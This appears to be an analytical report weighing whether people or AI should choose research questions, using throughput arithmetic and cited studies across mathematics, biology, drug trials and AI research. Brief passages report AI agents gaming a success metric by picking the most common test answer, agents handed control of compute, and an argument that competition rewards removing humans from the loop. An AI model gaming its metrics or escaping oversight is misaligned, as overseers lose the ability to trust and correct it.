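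Pal and Mueller applied the tool to the first 103 FARS papers and found that weak comparisons with earlier methods and missing statistical tests were much more common among the lowest-scoring papers. A scientist could use this finding to correct the system once instead of criticising each paper separately. However, the tool gets its quality scores from an AI reviewer, and about three-quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6 out of 10, so the scores do little to separate good papers from average ones. Pal and Mueller don't report how much reading time the tool saves, and they state that it doesn't test whether any paper's claims are true.

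### How much of this comes from people choosing the questions

People would want most of these results checked whoever had chosen the questions, so keeping that choice with people adds little checking time. Human choice can also make checking easier. The 50 Erdős answers that solved the wrong problem did so because the system interpreted the question differently from the mathematicians. If people state the question precisely in Lean before the work starts, they don't have to check afterwards that the system answered the question they meant. People who choose a question also know in advance why they want the answer. The October manuscripts mostly concern problems that mathematicians already cared about, whereas a reader of a FARS paper must first work out whether its question was worth asking.

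Human choice adds the time people spend writing questions or reviewing those an AI has proposed. This time grows with the number of attempts, while reading time grows with the number of answers. If people had spent five minutes on each of OpenAI's 4,000 problems, they would have spent 333 hours in total, about 8% of the time needed to read the manuscripts once. At an hour each, they would have spent 4,000 hours, nearly as long as the reading. Problems from an existing list need much less than an hour each, but new ones could easily need more.

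Human choice may also add delays if people have to understand one result before choosing the next question. In a hypothetical chain of ten questions, each depends on the previous answer. The AI takes three hours to answer each question and almost no time to choose one itself. A person takes a day to choose a question and three days to study a result properly.

| What people study | People choose each question | AI chooses each question |
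|---|---|---|
| All ten results | 41 days | 31 days |
| Only the last result | 14 days | 4 days |

Human choice adds ten days in both rows, one for each question. But the bottom row assumes that people can choose well after reading only the statement of each result. If they also need to understand the proof, they have to study all ten results, and the right comparison may be 41 days against four. Extra readers would widen the gap in the top row too, because once an AI has finished its chain, ten people can study the ten results at the same time and be done in three days, while people who are choosing each question must study the results one after another.

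Whether the statement is enough probably depends on the question. In a series like the weakened ciphers, the next question is obvious even to someone who hasn't read the attack. But someone who wants to use a method in another field has to know how it works, and according to Trombetti, the most valuable part of a paper is sometimes an argument deep inside it that has little to do with the main theorem. People who choose questions from statements alone would avoid most of the waiting, but they would miss the questions that such methods and arguments suggest.

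## Is the science better or worse when people choose the questions?

The delays counted so far don't show whether human choice leads to fewer discoveries, because a slower laboratory that picks better questions may discover just as much. Suppose an AI that chooses its own questions completes 100 projects a year and 10% of them succeed, producing ten discoveries. If the laboratory completes only 50 projects when people choose, 20% of them must succeed to match the AI, assuming every success is worth the same.

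In general, people break even if they raise the success rate by the same factor that they cut throughput. If human choice cut throughput twentyfold, the laboratory would complete only five projects a year. Even if all five succeeded, each discovery would have to be worth twice as much as one of the AI's to break even. But where laboratory work limits the number of projects, as in much of biomedicine, human choice reduces throughput very little, so there would be a net gain even if people chose only slightly better than the AI.

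Nearly all the experiments that could show such an edge compare hypotheses or methods for a question that people had already set. They are therefore better evidence about those lower-level choices than about choosing the question itself.

### Five picks for liver fibrosis

Neither of the drugs Gary Peltz chose for liver fibrosis worked, while two of Co-Scientist's three did. According to Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026), he chose drugs that were well represented in the fibrosis literature. One of Co-Scientist's successful drugs had appeared in only a handful of fibrosis papers.

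Peltz had sensible reasons for choosing his two targets. Guan and colleagues explain that he chose the enzyme EZH2 because drugs against it had reduced scarring in two kinds of mice, and a pair of proteins because they interact with molecules active in scarred livers. Co-Scientist's best pick, the cancer drug vorinostat, prevented 91% of the changes in DNA packaging that a scarring signal normally causes.

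Chance could easily explain the score, though. If exactly two of the five picks were going to work, and each pick was equally likely to be one of them, both would be Co-Scientist's 30% of the time. Guan and colleagues also describe Peltz's targets as "other" ones, chosen for comparison. If he had to avoid the targets on Co-Scientist's list, he couldn't have picked the two that worked. And people had narrowed the system's search to epigenomic changes, so they deserve some of the credit for vorinostat.

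### Ideas before and after someone tries them

The larger comparisons come from AI research, where testing an idea takes relatively few resources. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with language, either wrote ideas or reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The reviewers judged the AI's ideas slightly less feasible but more novel than people's. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the study's average novelty scores as 5.64 out of 10 for the AI and 4.84 for people.

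*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), by the same team, tested how good the ideas were in practice. 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, which took about 100 hours on average. The AI had produced 24 of the ideas and people had produced 19. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the resulting papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

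| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower, but with only 43 ideas that difference could be due to chance. Researchers spent an average of 113 hours on the human ideas and 94 on the AI ideas, which may have helped the human ones. They changed only about three experimental details per project and never the core method, so they didn't improve either set much.

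These results suggest that reviewers can't reliably judge questions by reading them. Before the experiments, expert reviewers clearly preferred the set of ideas that turned out to be no better and possibly worse. Si and colleagues found that scores before execution were mostly weak predictors of scores afterwards. Among the AI's ideas, higher excitement scores before execution even tended to go with lower ones afterwards.

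The AI in that study was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is more than two years old. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and collected more than 90,000 research proposals. Eleven reviewers then compared 96 of the proposals with 96 papers that people published in 2026, without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was small for presentation (58 against 63) but large for expected success (50 against 71), so newer models also seem to produce ideas that read better than they work.

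The comparison favours people in one respect, because the papers' authors had already tried their ideas and thought the results worth publishing, whereas nobody had tried the proposals. Reviewers also guessed that an AI had written 86% of the proposals, which may have affected their scores. Most of the six models are small or cheap. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, beat the papers on contribution, 64 to 54, but still trailed on expected success. Zhong and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

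The models' proposals shared a problem or motivation with the human papers far more often than an approach or a research plan. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because human papers also share problems with one another more often than approaches. But Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is deciding how to pursue a problem. If so, people might add more by choosing the approach than by choosing the question, which is awkward for the usual plan of having people pick the problem and machines work out how to solve it.

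However, resemblance to human work is a poor measure of quality. Ideas from Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human papers, but reviewers rated its proposals lowest.

The biggest study outside computer science is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took puzzles from recent preprints, mainly in biology and medicine, and had 26 models propose hypotheses. Then 6,749 of the preprints' authors rated the AI's hypotheses in their own subjects. They didn't rate human hypotheses on the same scale, so the study doesn't show whether the AI's or the humans' were better.

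Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced a wider range of hypotheses than other models. The researchers could not establish whether that range was wider or narrower than people's. But people were more likely than any of the models to propose a null hypothesis, such as that a gene has no effect on a disease. The researchers suggest that models rarely do this because journals publish few null results for them to learn from. If models chose the hypotheses, scientists could keep looking for effects that don't exist.

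### Who can tell which ideas will work?

An AI or a person who writes mediocre ideas could still choose well among them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested this with pairs of ideas from conference papers, in which one idea had performed better in experiments. A version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on such pairs and a tool for finding papers picked the better performer 64.4% of the time in natural language processing. It beat a group of 25 human experts by a wide margin.

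General ability doesn't seem to be enough to forecast which research ideas will succeed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on 11,488 pairs of ideas with known results beat much larger frontier models that had no such training.

Even so, the gain from choosing between two ideas is limited. Suppose exactly one idea in each pair works. A coin toss picks it half the time, so a chooser who is right 64.4% of the time gets 1.29 times as many successes. That would justify losing at most 22% of throughput. A perfect chooser would only double the successes. Good judgement can help more with long lists, because most of the ideas on them may be bad.

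Other tests measure whether an AI agrees with experts, and their results vary. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used 92 pairs of AI safety proposals that experienced researchers had scored and discussed. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. The test included only pairs on which the researchers felt strongly, so human agreement is probably lower on ordinary proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the model could form a considered view, because the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model had no web search.

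In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), by contrast, an AI judge and an expert agreed 68% of the time about which of two research reports was better, while two experts agreed only 58% of the time. That test covered just ten pairs of reports. *Ideation Arena* (2026) used more than 6,000 comparisons by 105 computer scientists, and the best AI judge scored about 73% for agreement with them.

Agreement with experts is the less useful target, because expert opinion predicted results badly in the study by Si and colleagues. A trained AI chose better than people on the test that used real outcomes. But those outcomes were benchmark scores in AI research, which show whether a method worked, not whether the question was worth asking. People have no comparable record of right and wrong answers about which questions are worth asking.

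### When people pick from an AI's proposals

Many laboratories will probably let an AI propose questions and a person choose among them, and experiments on human-AI teams give some reason to worry about this. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The teams fell short on tasks that involved making decisions and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person was better alone, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better alone.

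Picking from a list of AI hypotheses is a decision. Suppose the AI's top choice is right in 70 cases out of 100 and the person overrules it in 20. If the AI would have been right in 12 of those 20 and the person is right in eight, the total falls to 66, so the person has spent time making the science slightly worse. Writing a question and refining it with an AI's help is closer to creative work, for which the evidence is more encouraging.

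Most of these experiments differ greatly from research, though. Many involved decisions with a known right answer, such as whether a medical image showed a disease, and the experiments predate today's reasoning models. The teams also did worse only when compared with the better partner working alone. On average, they did better than people working alone, so the finding is an argument against overruling a superior AI, not against using one.

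Ratings collected by Bao and colleagues suggest how scientists might go wrong when they overrule an AI. Scientists were more willing to adopt an AI hypothesis if it resembled their own, although they rated such hypotheses as less novel. They gave the probability that a hypothesis was true more than twice as much weight as its novelty. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to adopt AI hypotheses, even though they rated their quality no lower. Some of this caution may be reasonable, since a laboratory can usually test a familiar idea more cheaply. But scientists with these preferences would tend to reject unexpected hypotheses, which are a large part of the reason for asking an AI.

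One much-cited study of scientists' judgement should carry no weight. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported that an AI tool greatly increased discoveries at a materials laboratory, and that the best scientists gained most because they could tell which suggestions to pursue. In 2025 MIT, where its author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings.

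### The same AI with and without human direction

A cleaner comparison is to run the same system with and without human direction, but few teams have done this. Agent Laboratory, a system that Schmidgall and colleagues introduced in 2025, produced better research when people gave feedback at each stage. But a person supplied the research idea either way, so the comparison measures only the effect of human help in carrying out the research. The system in Weidener, Brkić and colleagues' *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) can run by itself or pause for a person when findings conflict or the research could go in incompatible directions. The team tested only its data-analysis agent, so the paper doesn't show whether the pauses improve the research.

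Two experiments from Anthropic's research programmes come closer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked Claude agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. A team of nine agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

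Each of those nine agents had started with a different research direction. Another nine started without one. They soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, and they improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. But Wen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that more detailed human control, prescribing how the agents should work, often made them perform worse.

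A second experiment, in August 2026, found no benefit from human direction. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents based on a newer Claude model to reduce faults such as deception and flattery in small language models. The team collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers and started one run with each. The agents had to try the idea faithfully before they could abandon it. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction from the start. Both sets did about equally well. Giving five agents working together five different human ideas didn't help either.

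These results don't necessarily conflict. The directions in the April experiment may have helped only because they differed from one another, since any nine distinct starting points would have spread the agents out. The newer agents may also have needed less help, and they began with a shared survey of earlier methods. The April result rests on a single team for each condition, so luck could have played a part. The August comparison is stronger evidence because it included 60 runs.

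Chen and colleagues also compared the researchers' ideas with the agents' methods. The best AI method beat the best human idea for all seven faults the researchers had worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, it was the best of about 150 methods the agents had tested, while the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents may therefore have done better because they made more attempts, not because each attempt was better. Those extra attempts were inexpensive, since an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

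In both experiments, people set the problem and decided how to measure success. Measuring success proved hard. In the April study, agents found that the most common answer to each problem in a mathematics test was often correct, which let them score well without solving the problem Wen and colleagues cared about. One of the agents' best methods gave no clear improvement when the team tried it on a full-size commercial model. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing good measures of success. Designing those measures is a large part of setting a problem, because it means deciding what counts as an answer.

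These experiments therefore support letting agents choose the hypotheses and methods while people choose the question. If the agents' hypotheses are as good as the researchers', the extra days people would take to choose hypotheses wouldn't improve the science.

### Does human choice keep science broad?

Scientists can choose each project well and still, as a field, study too few topics. The largest study of this, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, *Nature*, 2026), covers 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. But AI use was associated with a fall of almost 5% in the range of topics that scientists studied collectively.

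People chose nearly all of those topics, so human choice didn't prevent the narrowing. It probably happened because AI tools work best where data are plentiful, and scientists move towards problems that suit their tools. Human choice protects breadth only if scientists are willing to pick questions that AI tools handle poorly.

Bao and colleagues studied another 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of papers that reported no null findings had been falling, but it rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In medicine, the spread of ideas widened at first and then narrowed. AI may have contributed to these changes, but other things changed in those years too, including the end of the pandemic. Bao and colleagues also built a simulation in which combining human and AI work did better than full automation. They assumed that more AI brings more shared errors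 and fewer null results, so the simulation illustrates the worry about these effects but doesn't test whether they occur.

If people don't choose the questions, AI might narrow science further. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) finds that AI ideas tend to connect existing lines of work or combine existing methods, while human researchers find gaps in more varied ways. Zhong and colleagues counted the kinds of task that DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed to work on in one field, research automation. When the model was not assigned a topic, its proposals covered 36 kinds, compared with 200 in the same number of human papers.

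Assigning a topic to each agent raised the count to 125, and also letting later agents see earlier proposals raised it to 192. Software assigned the topics according to how often they appeared in the literature, so no person chose them one by one. Much of the breadth that human choice provides may therefore be available without the delay, although the topics came from papers that people had written. The agents still combined tasks and methods differently from people, and covered only about half of the human combinations.

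### A theorem about human guidance

In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) argue mathematically that people can widen what AI finds. They model discovery as a loop in which an AI generates candidate findings, a checker accepts some of them, and the AI trains on the accepted ones. If training never raises any candidate's probability of being generated from zero, the system can never discover anything outside its original range.

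Training on past successes can also shrink the range of findings the AI reaches in practice. Suppose an accepted finding and an untried one start out equally likely, and each round doubles the odds of the accepted one relative to the other. After ten rounds the untried finding is 1,024 times less likely than the accepted one, and the system may never reach it. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that pulling the AI back towards its original distribution in every round prevents this shrinkage. This needs no human, but it doesn't add findings that were outside the original range.

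Their theorem on guidance assumes that human guidance keeps every valid finding the AI could already reach and adds at least one that it couldn't. It concludes that the set of reachable findings grows. This follows almost directly from the assumption, and the theorem doesn't show that real scientists give guidance of this kind. The argument would apply equally well if the guidance came from a second AI or a program that made random changes instead of a human, as long as it added something valid. A reachable finding may also be so improbable that the system never makes it.

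A second theorem describes how much people help, as a product of three factors:

Gain = guidance × verification × generation

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 candidates, of which 1% are new and valid, and the checker accepts half of those. That makes five discoveries. If a person's guidance triples the share to 3%, the first factor is 3. If the person's help with checking raises the acceptance rate to 60%, the second factor is 1.2, and the system now makes 18 discoveries. If the person's own candidates add another 1.8 discoveries on average, the third factor is 1.1, and the total gain is 3 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 3.96. The formula holds only when new findings are rare enough that duplicates don't matter.

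It also leaves out any candidates lost while the AI waits for guidance, because it assumes that the AI produces 1,000 with or without the person. If waiting cut that number to 500, the total would be 10.8 discoveries, still about twice what the AI finds alone. If waiting cut it to 100, the total would be 3.6, fewer than the AI finds alone.

Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats discoveries as separate items in a fixed space, which leaves out new ways of framing a problem. This omission matters because a person who reframes a question changes what the AI is looking for, and the formula has no term for whether the new target is worth more than the old one.

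## In which fields would human choice be the slowest step?

How long people can reasonably spend reframing a question depends on how long it takes to answer. With AI doing everything it can, an answer still takes years in some fields but only an afternoon in others. We can compare fields by supposing that a person spends a week choosing each question while all other work on it waits.

### Drug development

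The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used generative AI to discover and develop rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs for no known reason. In September 2026, the company announced that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large kind that regulators usually require before approving a drug (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

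Spending a week choosing the question would add about half a percent to that time. Starting the trial took longer than a week. Insilico Medicine published *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) on 7 July, nine weeks before it announced the first dose.

Faster machines would do little to change this. Each patient takes the drug daily for 52 weeks, according to *英矽智能rentosertib三期启动 全球首创AI药加速落地* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. If approval takes three and a half years, or 182 weeks, the other 130 weeks are spent on work such as recruiting patients, analysing data and regulatory review. If AI made that work ten times faster, the whole process would take 65 weeks, and a week of human choice would add 1.5%. Even if everything except the treatment took no time, the week would add less than 2%. The week would matter more only if regulators accepted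 a shorter trial, for example because an early change in patients' blood reliably predicted the later benefit.

Choosing badly causes a much longer delay than choosing slowly. Suppose a company runs one four-year trial at a time and half of the drugs that people choose succeed. It would get a successful drug every eight years on average. If an AI's choices succeeded 60% of the time, the company would get one every 6.7 years, so leaving the choice to people would delay each successful drug by an average of 16 months. The time people spend choosing would add only two weeks. If people were the better judges, the company would lose a similar amount of time by letting the AI choose.

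People can also take their time at the earlier stages, as long as trials remain scarce. If AI suggests a hundred promising molecules a month and the company can afford one large trial every four years, spending an extra month thinking about them needn't delay any trial.

### Laboratory science

In *Conjecture Machines*, Google DeepMind makes a similar argument about most experimental science. It builds on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances through conjectures and refutations. AI agents can now produce many conjectures with little effort, but refutations "remain physical and institutional", and therefore slow. A chemist looking for a new catalyst can use AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving algorithms, to search a huge range of candidates, but someone still has to make the best ones and measure how well they work.

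The essay draws on conversations with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers, so it is informed opinion rather than measurement, but it fits what other scientists report. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

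Automated laboratories are the obvious remedy, and Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are all investing in them. But Google DeepMind concedes that they are expensive, at an early stage and suited to only some fields. Automated laboratories also can't make cells grow or chemicals react faster.

Suppose an experiment needs two days of preparation, five days of cell growth and one day of measurement. If robots did the preparation and the measurement in two hours each, the experiment would take 5.2 days instead of eight, only about 1.5 times faster. Throughput could rise much more, because the robots might prepare hundreds of samples at once.

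A question usually takes many experiments to answer. If it takes 20, run one after another, the automated laboratory needs 103 days, and a week spent choosing the question adds 7%. If people also took a day to choose each experiment, that would add another 19%, a noticeable delay even where biology is the slowest step.

When laboratory time is scarce, scientists can choose questions while they wait for a slot, so choosing need not delay the work. But if they choose badly, they waste a slot that someone else could have used. Google DeepMind notes that many scientists already struggle to get time in shared facilities, and expects the shortage to get worse as AI produces more hypotheses.

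The length of an experiment affects how much deliberation is worthwhile. For a six-week experiment that succeeds 10% of the time, an extra week of thought is justified if it raises the success rate to at least 11.7%, even if the laboratory stands idle that week. If the laboratory is busy with something else, any improvement is worth having. If the experiment takes only a day, the success rate would have to rise from 10% to 80% to justify an idle week.

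When laboratory time is scarce, experiments should be chosen carefully, but not necessarily by humans. If an AI were better at predicting which experiments would work, the shortage would make each human mistake more serious.

More laboratories would ease the shortage. Google DeepMind says the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of automated facilities, and it recommends shared centres where scientists can book time, as they do at US national laboratories. Someone would have to decide who gets that time. Google DeepMind also asks how funders should respond if agents propose the best hypotheses for an entire field and very expensive plans to test them. If funders use an ordinary funding round, the committee will take longer than many of the experiments, whether people or agents chose the questions.

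### Mathematics, computing and existing data

Mathematics doesn't have to wait for cells to grow. The average result in OpenAI's October release took roughly three hours of computing, so spending a week choosing the question would have made the whole process take 57 times as long. In practice, the choice took almost no time because the problems already existed. Human choice could therefore slow mathematics either the least or the most of any field, depending on whether good open problems are still available.

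Understanding the answer is slow in both cases. Alex Davies, who leads work on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next. Understanding and choosing would then take up nearly all the turnaround time, and understanding would probably take longer, given the backlog of unread proofs.

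Much of computer science works the same way. AlphaEvolve runs unattended once someone has written the problem as code and supplied a way to score the solutions. If that preparation takes two days and the search takes one, the human work takes up two-thirds of the total time. That share falls when a good scoring program can be reused for many related problems. Some computing is also slow. A climate simulation can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, which gives people time to think about the next one.

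Some research on people and nature could become much faster because the data already exist. Google DeepMind expects that AI agents with secure access to the data could finish in days a dataset analysis that now takes years of doctoral work. If people then took a week to choose the question, the total time would at least double. But access to sensitive health and genetic records is restricted, and where permission takes months, choosing the question is still a small part of the wait.

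### AI research

Human choice is less likely to be the slowest step in AI research than in mathematics, because testing a new training method means training a model, which takes time on expensive chips. As in mathematics, though, an agent can write a program, run it and read the result without any lab work. Progress in AI research also matters to other fields, which use the resulting models.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in the company's own AI research, where AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate.

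Writing code had become faster. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, the AI-written share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%. One complex code migration went six times faster than it would have a year earlier. If research didn't speed up too, something other than coding was holding it back.

The 88% figure is weak evidence that people are the slowest step, because it measures the share of code changes that needed a person, not the hours that person spent. Suppose 100 changes used to take ten hours each, and 88 of them still need a person. If each of the 88 takes half an hour of human work, the total falls from 1,000 hours to 44. If each takes five hours, the total falls only to 440, though the figure is still 88%. Steering a code change also includes correcting mistakes and explaining details,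 which someone might have to do even if an AI had chosen the research question.

Computing power could explain the missing speed-up just as well. The table compares two imaginary laboratories in which AI makes coding ten times faster.

| Weeks per project | Short of computing power | Short of human time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, before AI | 2 | 2 |
| Running experiments on chips | 6 | 2 |
| Choosing and steering | 1 | 5 |
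| Reviewing results | 1 | 1 |
| Total before AI | 10 | 10 |
| Total with AI writing the code | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Total if AI also chose and steered instantly | 7.2 | 3.2 |

Both laboratories become about 1.2 times faster, which would be easy to miss in a year's results. But handing the choosing and steering to AI would save one laboratory one week and the other five weeks. So we can't tell which kind of laboratory Google has just from knowing that AI writes the code and that research has barely sped up.

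Some evidence suggests that Google was short of computing power. Google credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* said that Google's AI researchers and its cloud business had fought over computing power, and blamed poor allocation for some of DeepMind's difficulties. If chips were the limit, human choice delayed Google little, because experiments would have been waiting for chips anyway. However, extra computing power can also improve a model by allowing a larger training run, so Argon's score doesn't prove that researchers had been short of chips for their experiments.

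DeepMind also had troubles unrelated to either explanation. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described a difficult year at the laboratory, and SemiAnalysis reported many departures from its reinforcement learning teams. Losing experienced people could have cancelled out a real gain from AI. SemiAnalysis is not an entirely reliable guide, since it also put DeepMind's chances of regaining the lead at zero, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index that October.

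AI may also be speeding up research somewhat even if the rate of progress is steady. If each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last, a laboratory has to do more research every year to keep improving at the same pace. AI's help might have prevented a slowdown, but an index of capability could not show this.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law would predict. Letting AI choose the questions would do little to relieve that bottleneck unless it also reduced the amount of code people had to review. The article also describes Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors and only computing power limits the pace. A laboratory could therefore be short of human time now and of chips later.

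### Work that tries to separate ideas, people and chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute research labour for computing power. In their basic model, the two were substitutes, which would mean that more thinking could make up for a shortage of chips. In a second model, which allowed for the growing size of the leading AI models, they were complements, so a shortage of chips would limit progress even with unlimited thinking. The second model seems closer to how these companies work, because an idea that helps a small AI model may fail on a large one, and testing it at full size gets more expensive as AI models grow. But the sample is only four companies, and the data end before AI agents did much of the research.

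Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents built on recent frontier models to invent, without human help, a training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement.

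This suggests that some human steering makes up for what agents can't yet do. If Google had removed its researchers from those 88% of changes, research might have slowed. But the test covers only one technique, and thousands of dollars is very little compared with a large laboratory's budget. Agents may do well when they can cheaply try a hundred variations against a clear measure, as in Anthropic's August experiment, and badly when success takes an unusual idea. If so, human choice would be most valuable for questions without such a measure.

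Google DeepMind's own account had changed by the end of November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that AI helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and fix errors. Kavukcuoglu did not say that this process runs without people.

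The two accounts could both be true. Google's October report covered the whole research process up to Argon, while Kavukcuoglu was discussing four models released in the five weeks to 18 November. AI's contribution may have grown in between. But "a major factor" could mean almost any amount, and four releases so close together are weak evidence of faster research, because the models may share much of the same work. The report used an index, so it deserves more weight for the period it covers.

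*Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu also described agents controlling part of the laboratory's computing power and deciding which experiments to run with it for the next Gemini model. People had presumably set the aim of building a better Gemini, but they gave up the choice of experiments, which has to be made most often and would therefore cause the most delay. The laboratory hasn't disclosed how much of its computing power the agents control, so outsiders can't tell whether this change contributed to the recent gains.

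The right-hand column of this last table assumes that a person takes one calendar week to choose a question and that no other work on it can start during that week. The times are examples from each field, not averages.

| Field | Slowest remaining step | Time for one question | Likely cost of a human choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Treating patients and getting approval | 3 to 4 years for rentosertib | Less than 1% longer |
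| Cell and animal biology | Waiting for cells or tumours to grow | 3.6 months in the best case that Hebenstreit and colleagues describe | About 6% longer |
| Rapid drug testing | Choosing, if the test needs no further preparation | 24 hours at the start-up Capable | Up to 8 times as long |
| Analysis of existing data | Getting access, then choosing | Days, if agents have access | At least twice as long |
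| Mathematics, from a list of open problems | Understanding the answer | About 3 hours of computing | Almost none, since choosing takes minutes |
| Mathematics, with a new question | Choosing and understanding | About 3 hours of computing | More than 50 times as long |
| AI research | Computing power or human time | 5 days in Anthropic's April experiment | None if chips are busy anyway; more than twice as long if they stand idle |

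## Would rivals who let AI choose pull ahead?

A laboratory might accept the delay from human choice if every other laboratory did too. But suppose two AI laboratories each need five days to answer a question, and each question depends on the previous answer. If a person takes a week to choose each question in the first laboratory and an AI takes an hour in the second, the first answers about 30 questions in a year and the second about 72. Even if the person took only a day, the first laboratory would answer about 12 fewer questions than the second.

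### The growing reward for removing people

Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher who writes about AI, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition favours the second laboratory. A tool AI gives advice and leaves people to act on it, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route, while an agent AI acts by itself. Branwen is answering the proposal that AI would be safe if people approved and carried out every action, which is much more restrictive than having people choose the questions.

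One of Branwen's examples is high-frequency trading, in which software trades in fractions of a second. Suppose a person who oversees the software accounts for half the delay in each decision. By Amdahl's law, better software can never make the firm more than twice as fast while the person stays. But the faster the software gets, the more speed the firm would gain by removing the person. Removing the person would make the firm twice as fast with the original software, 11 times as fast with software ten times faster, and 101 times as fast with software 100 times faster.

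When the reward is that large, a firm may gain by replacing the person with an AI that is worse in many other respects. A laboratory could gain in the same way. If it answered 11 times as many questions, its answers would be worth more in total even if each was worth only a tenth as much.

Removing people is also risky. Branwen mentions the losses of the trading firm Knight Capital and explains that firms with few people in the loop may not understand a fault in time to stop it. But such faults are rare, while the extra speed helps every day.

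### Chess teams

Human choice can also become harmful in itself. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the computer but still helped a great deal by choosing among its suggested moves. Around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now mostly prepare the computer's openings and look for new ones.

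If research follows the same course, people who pick among an AI's suggestions will improve the results for a while and then make them worse. The earlier experiments on human-AI teams also support this prediction, at least for decisions that the AI makes better than people do.

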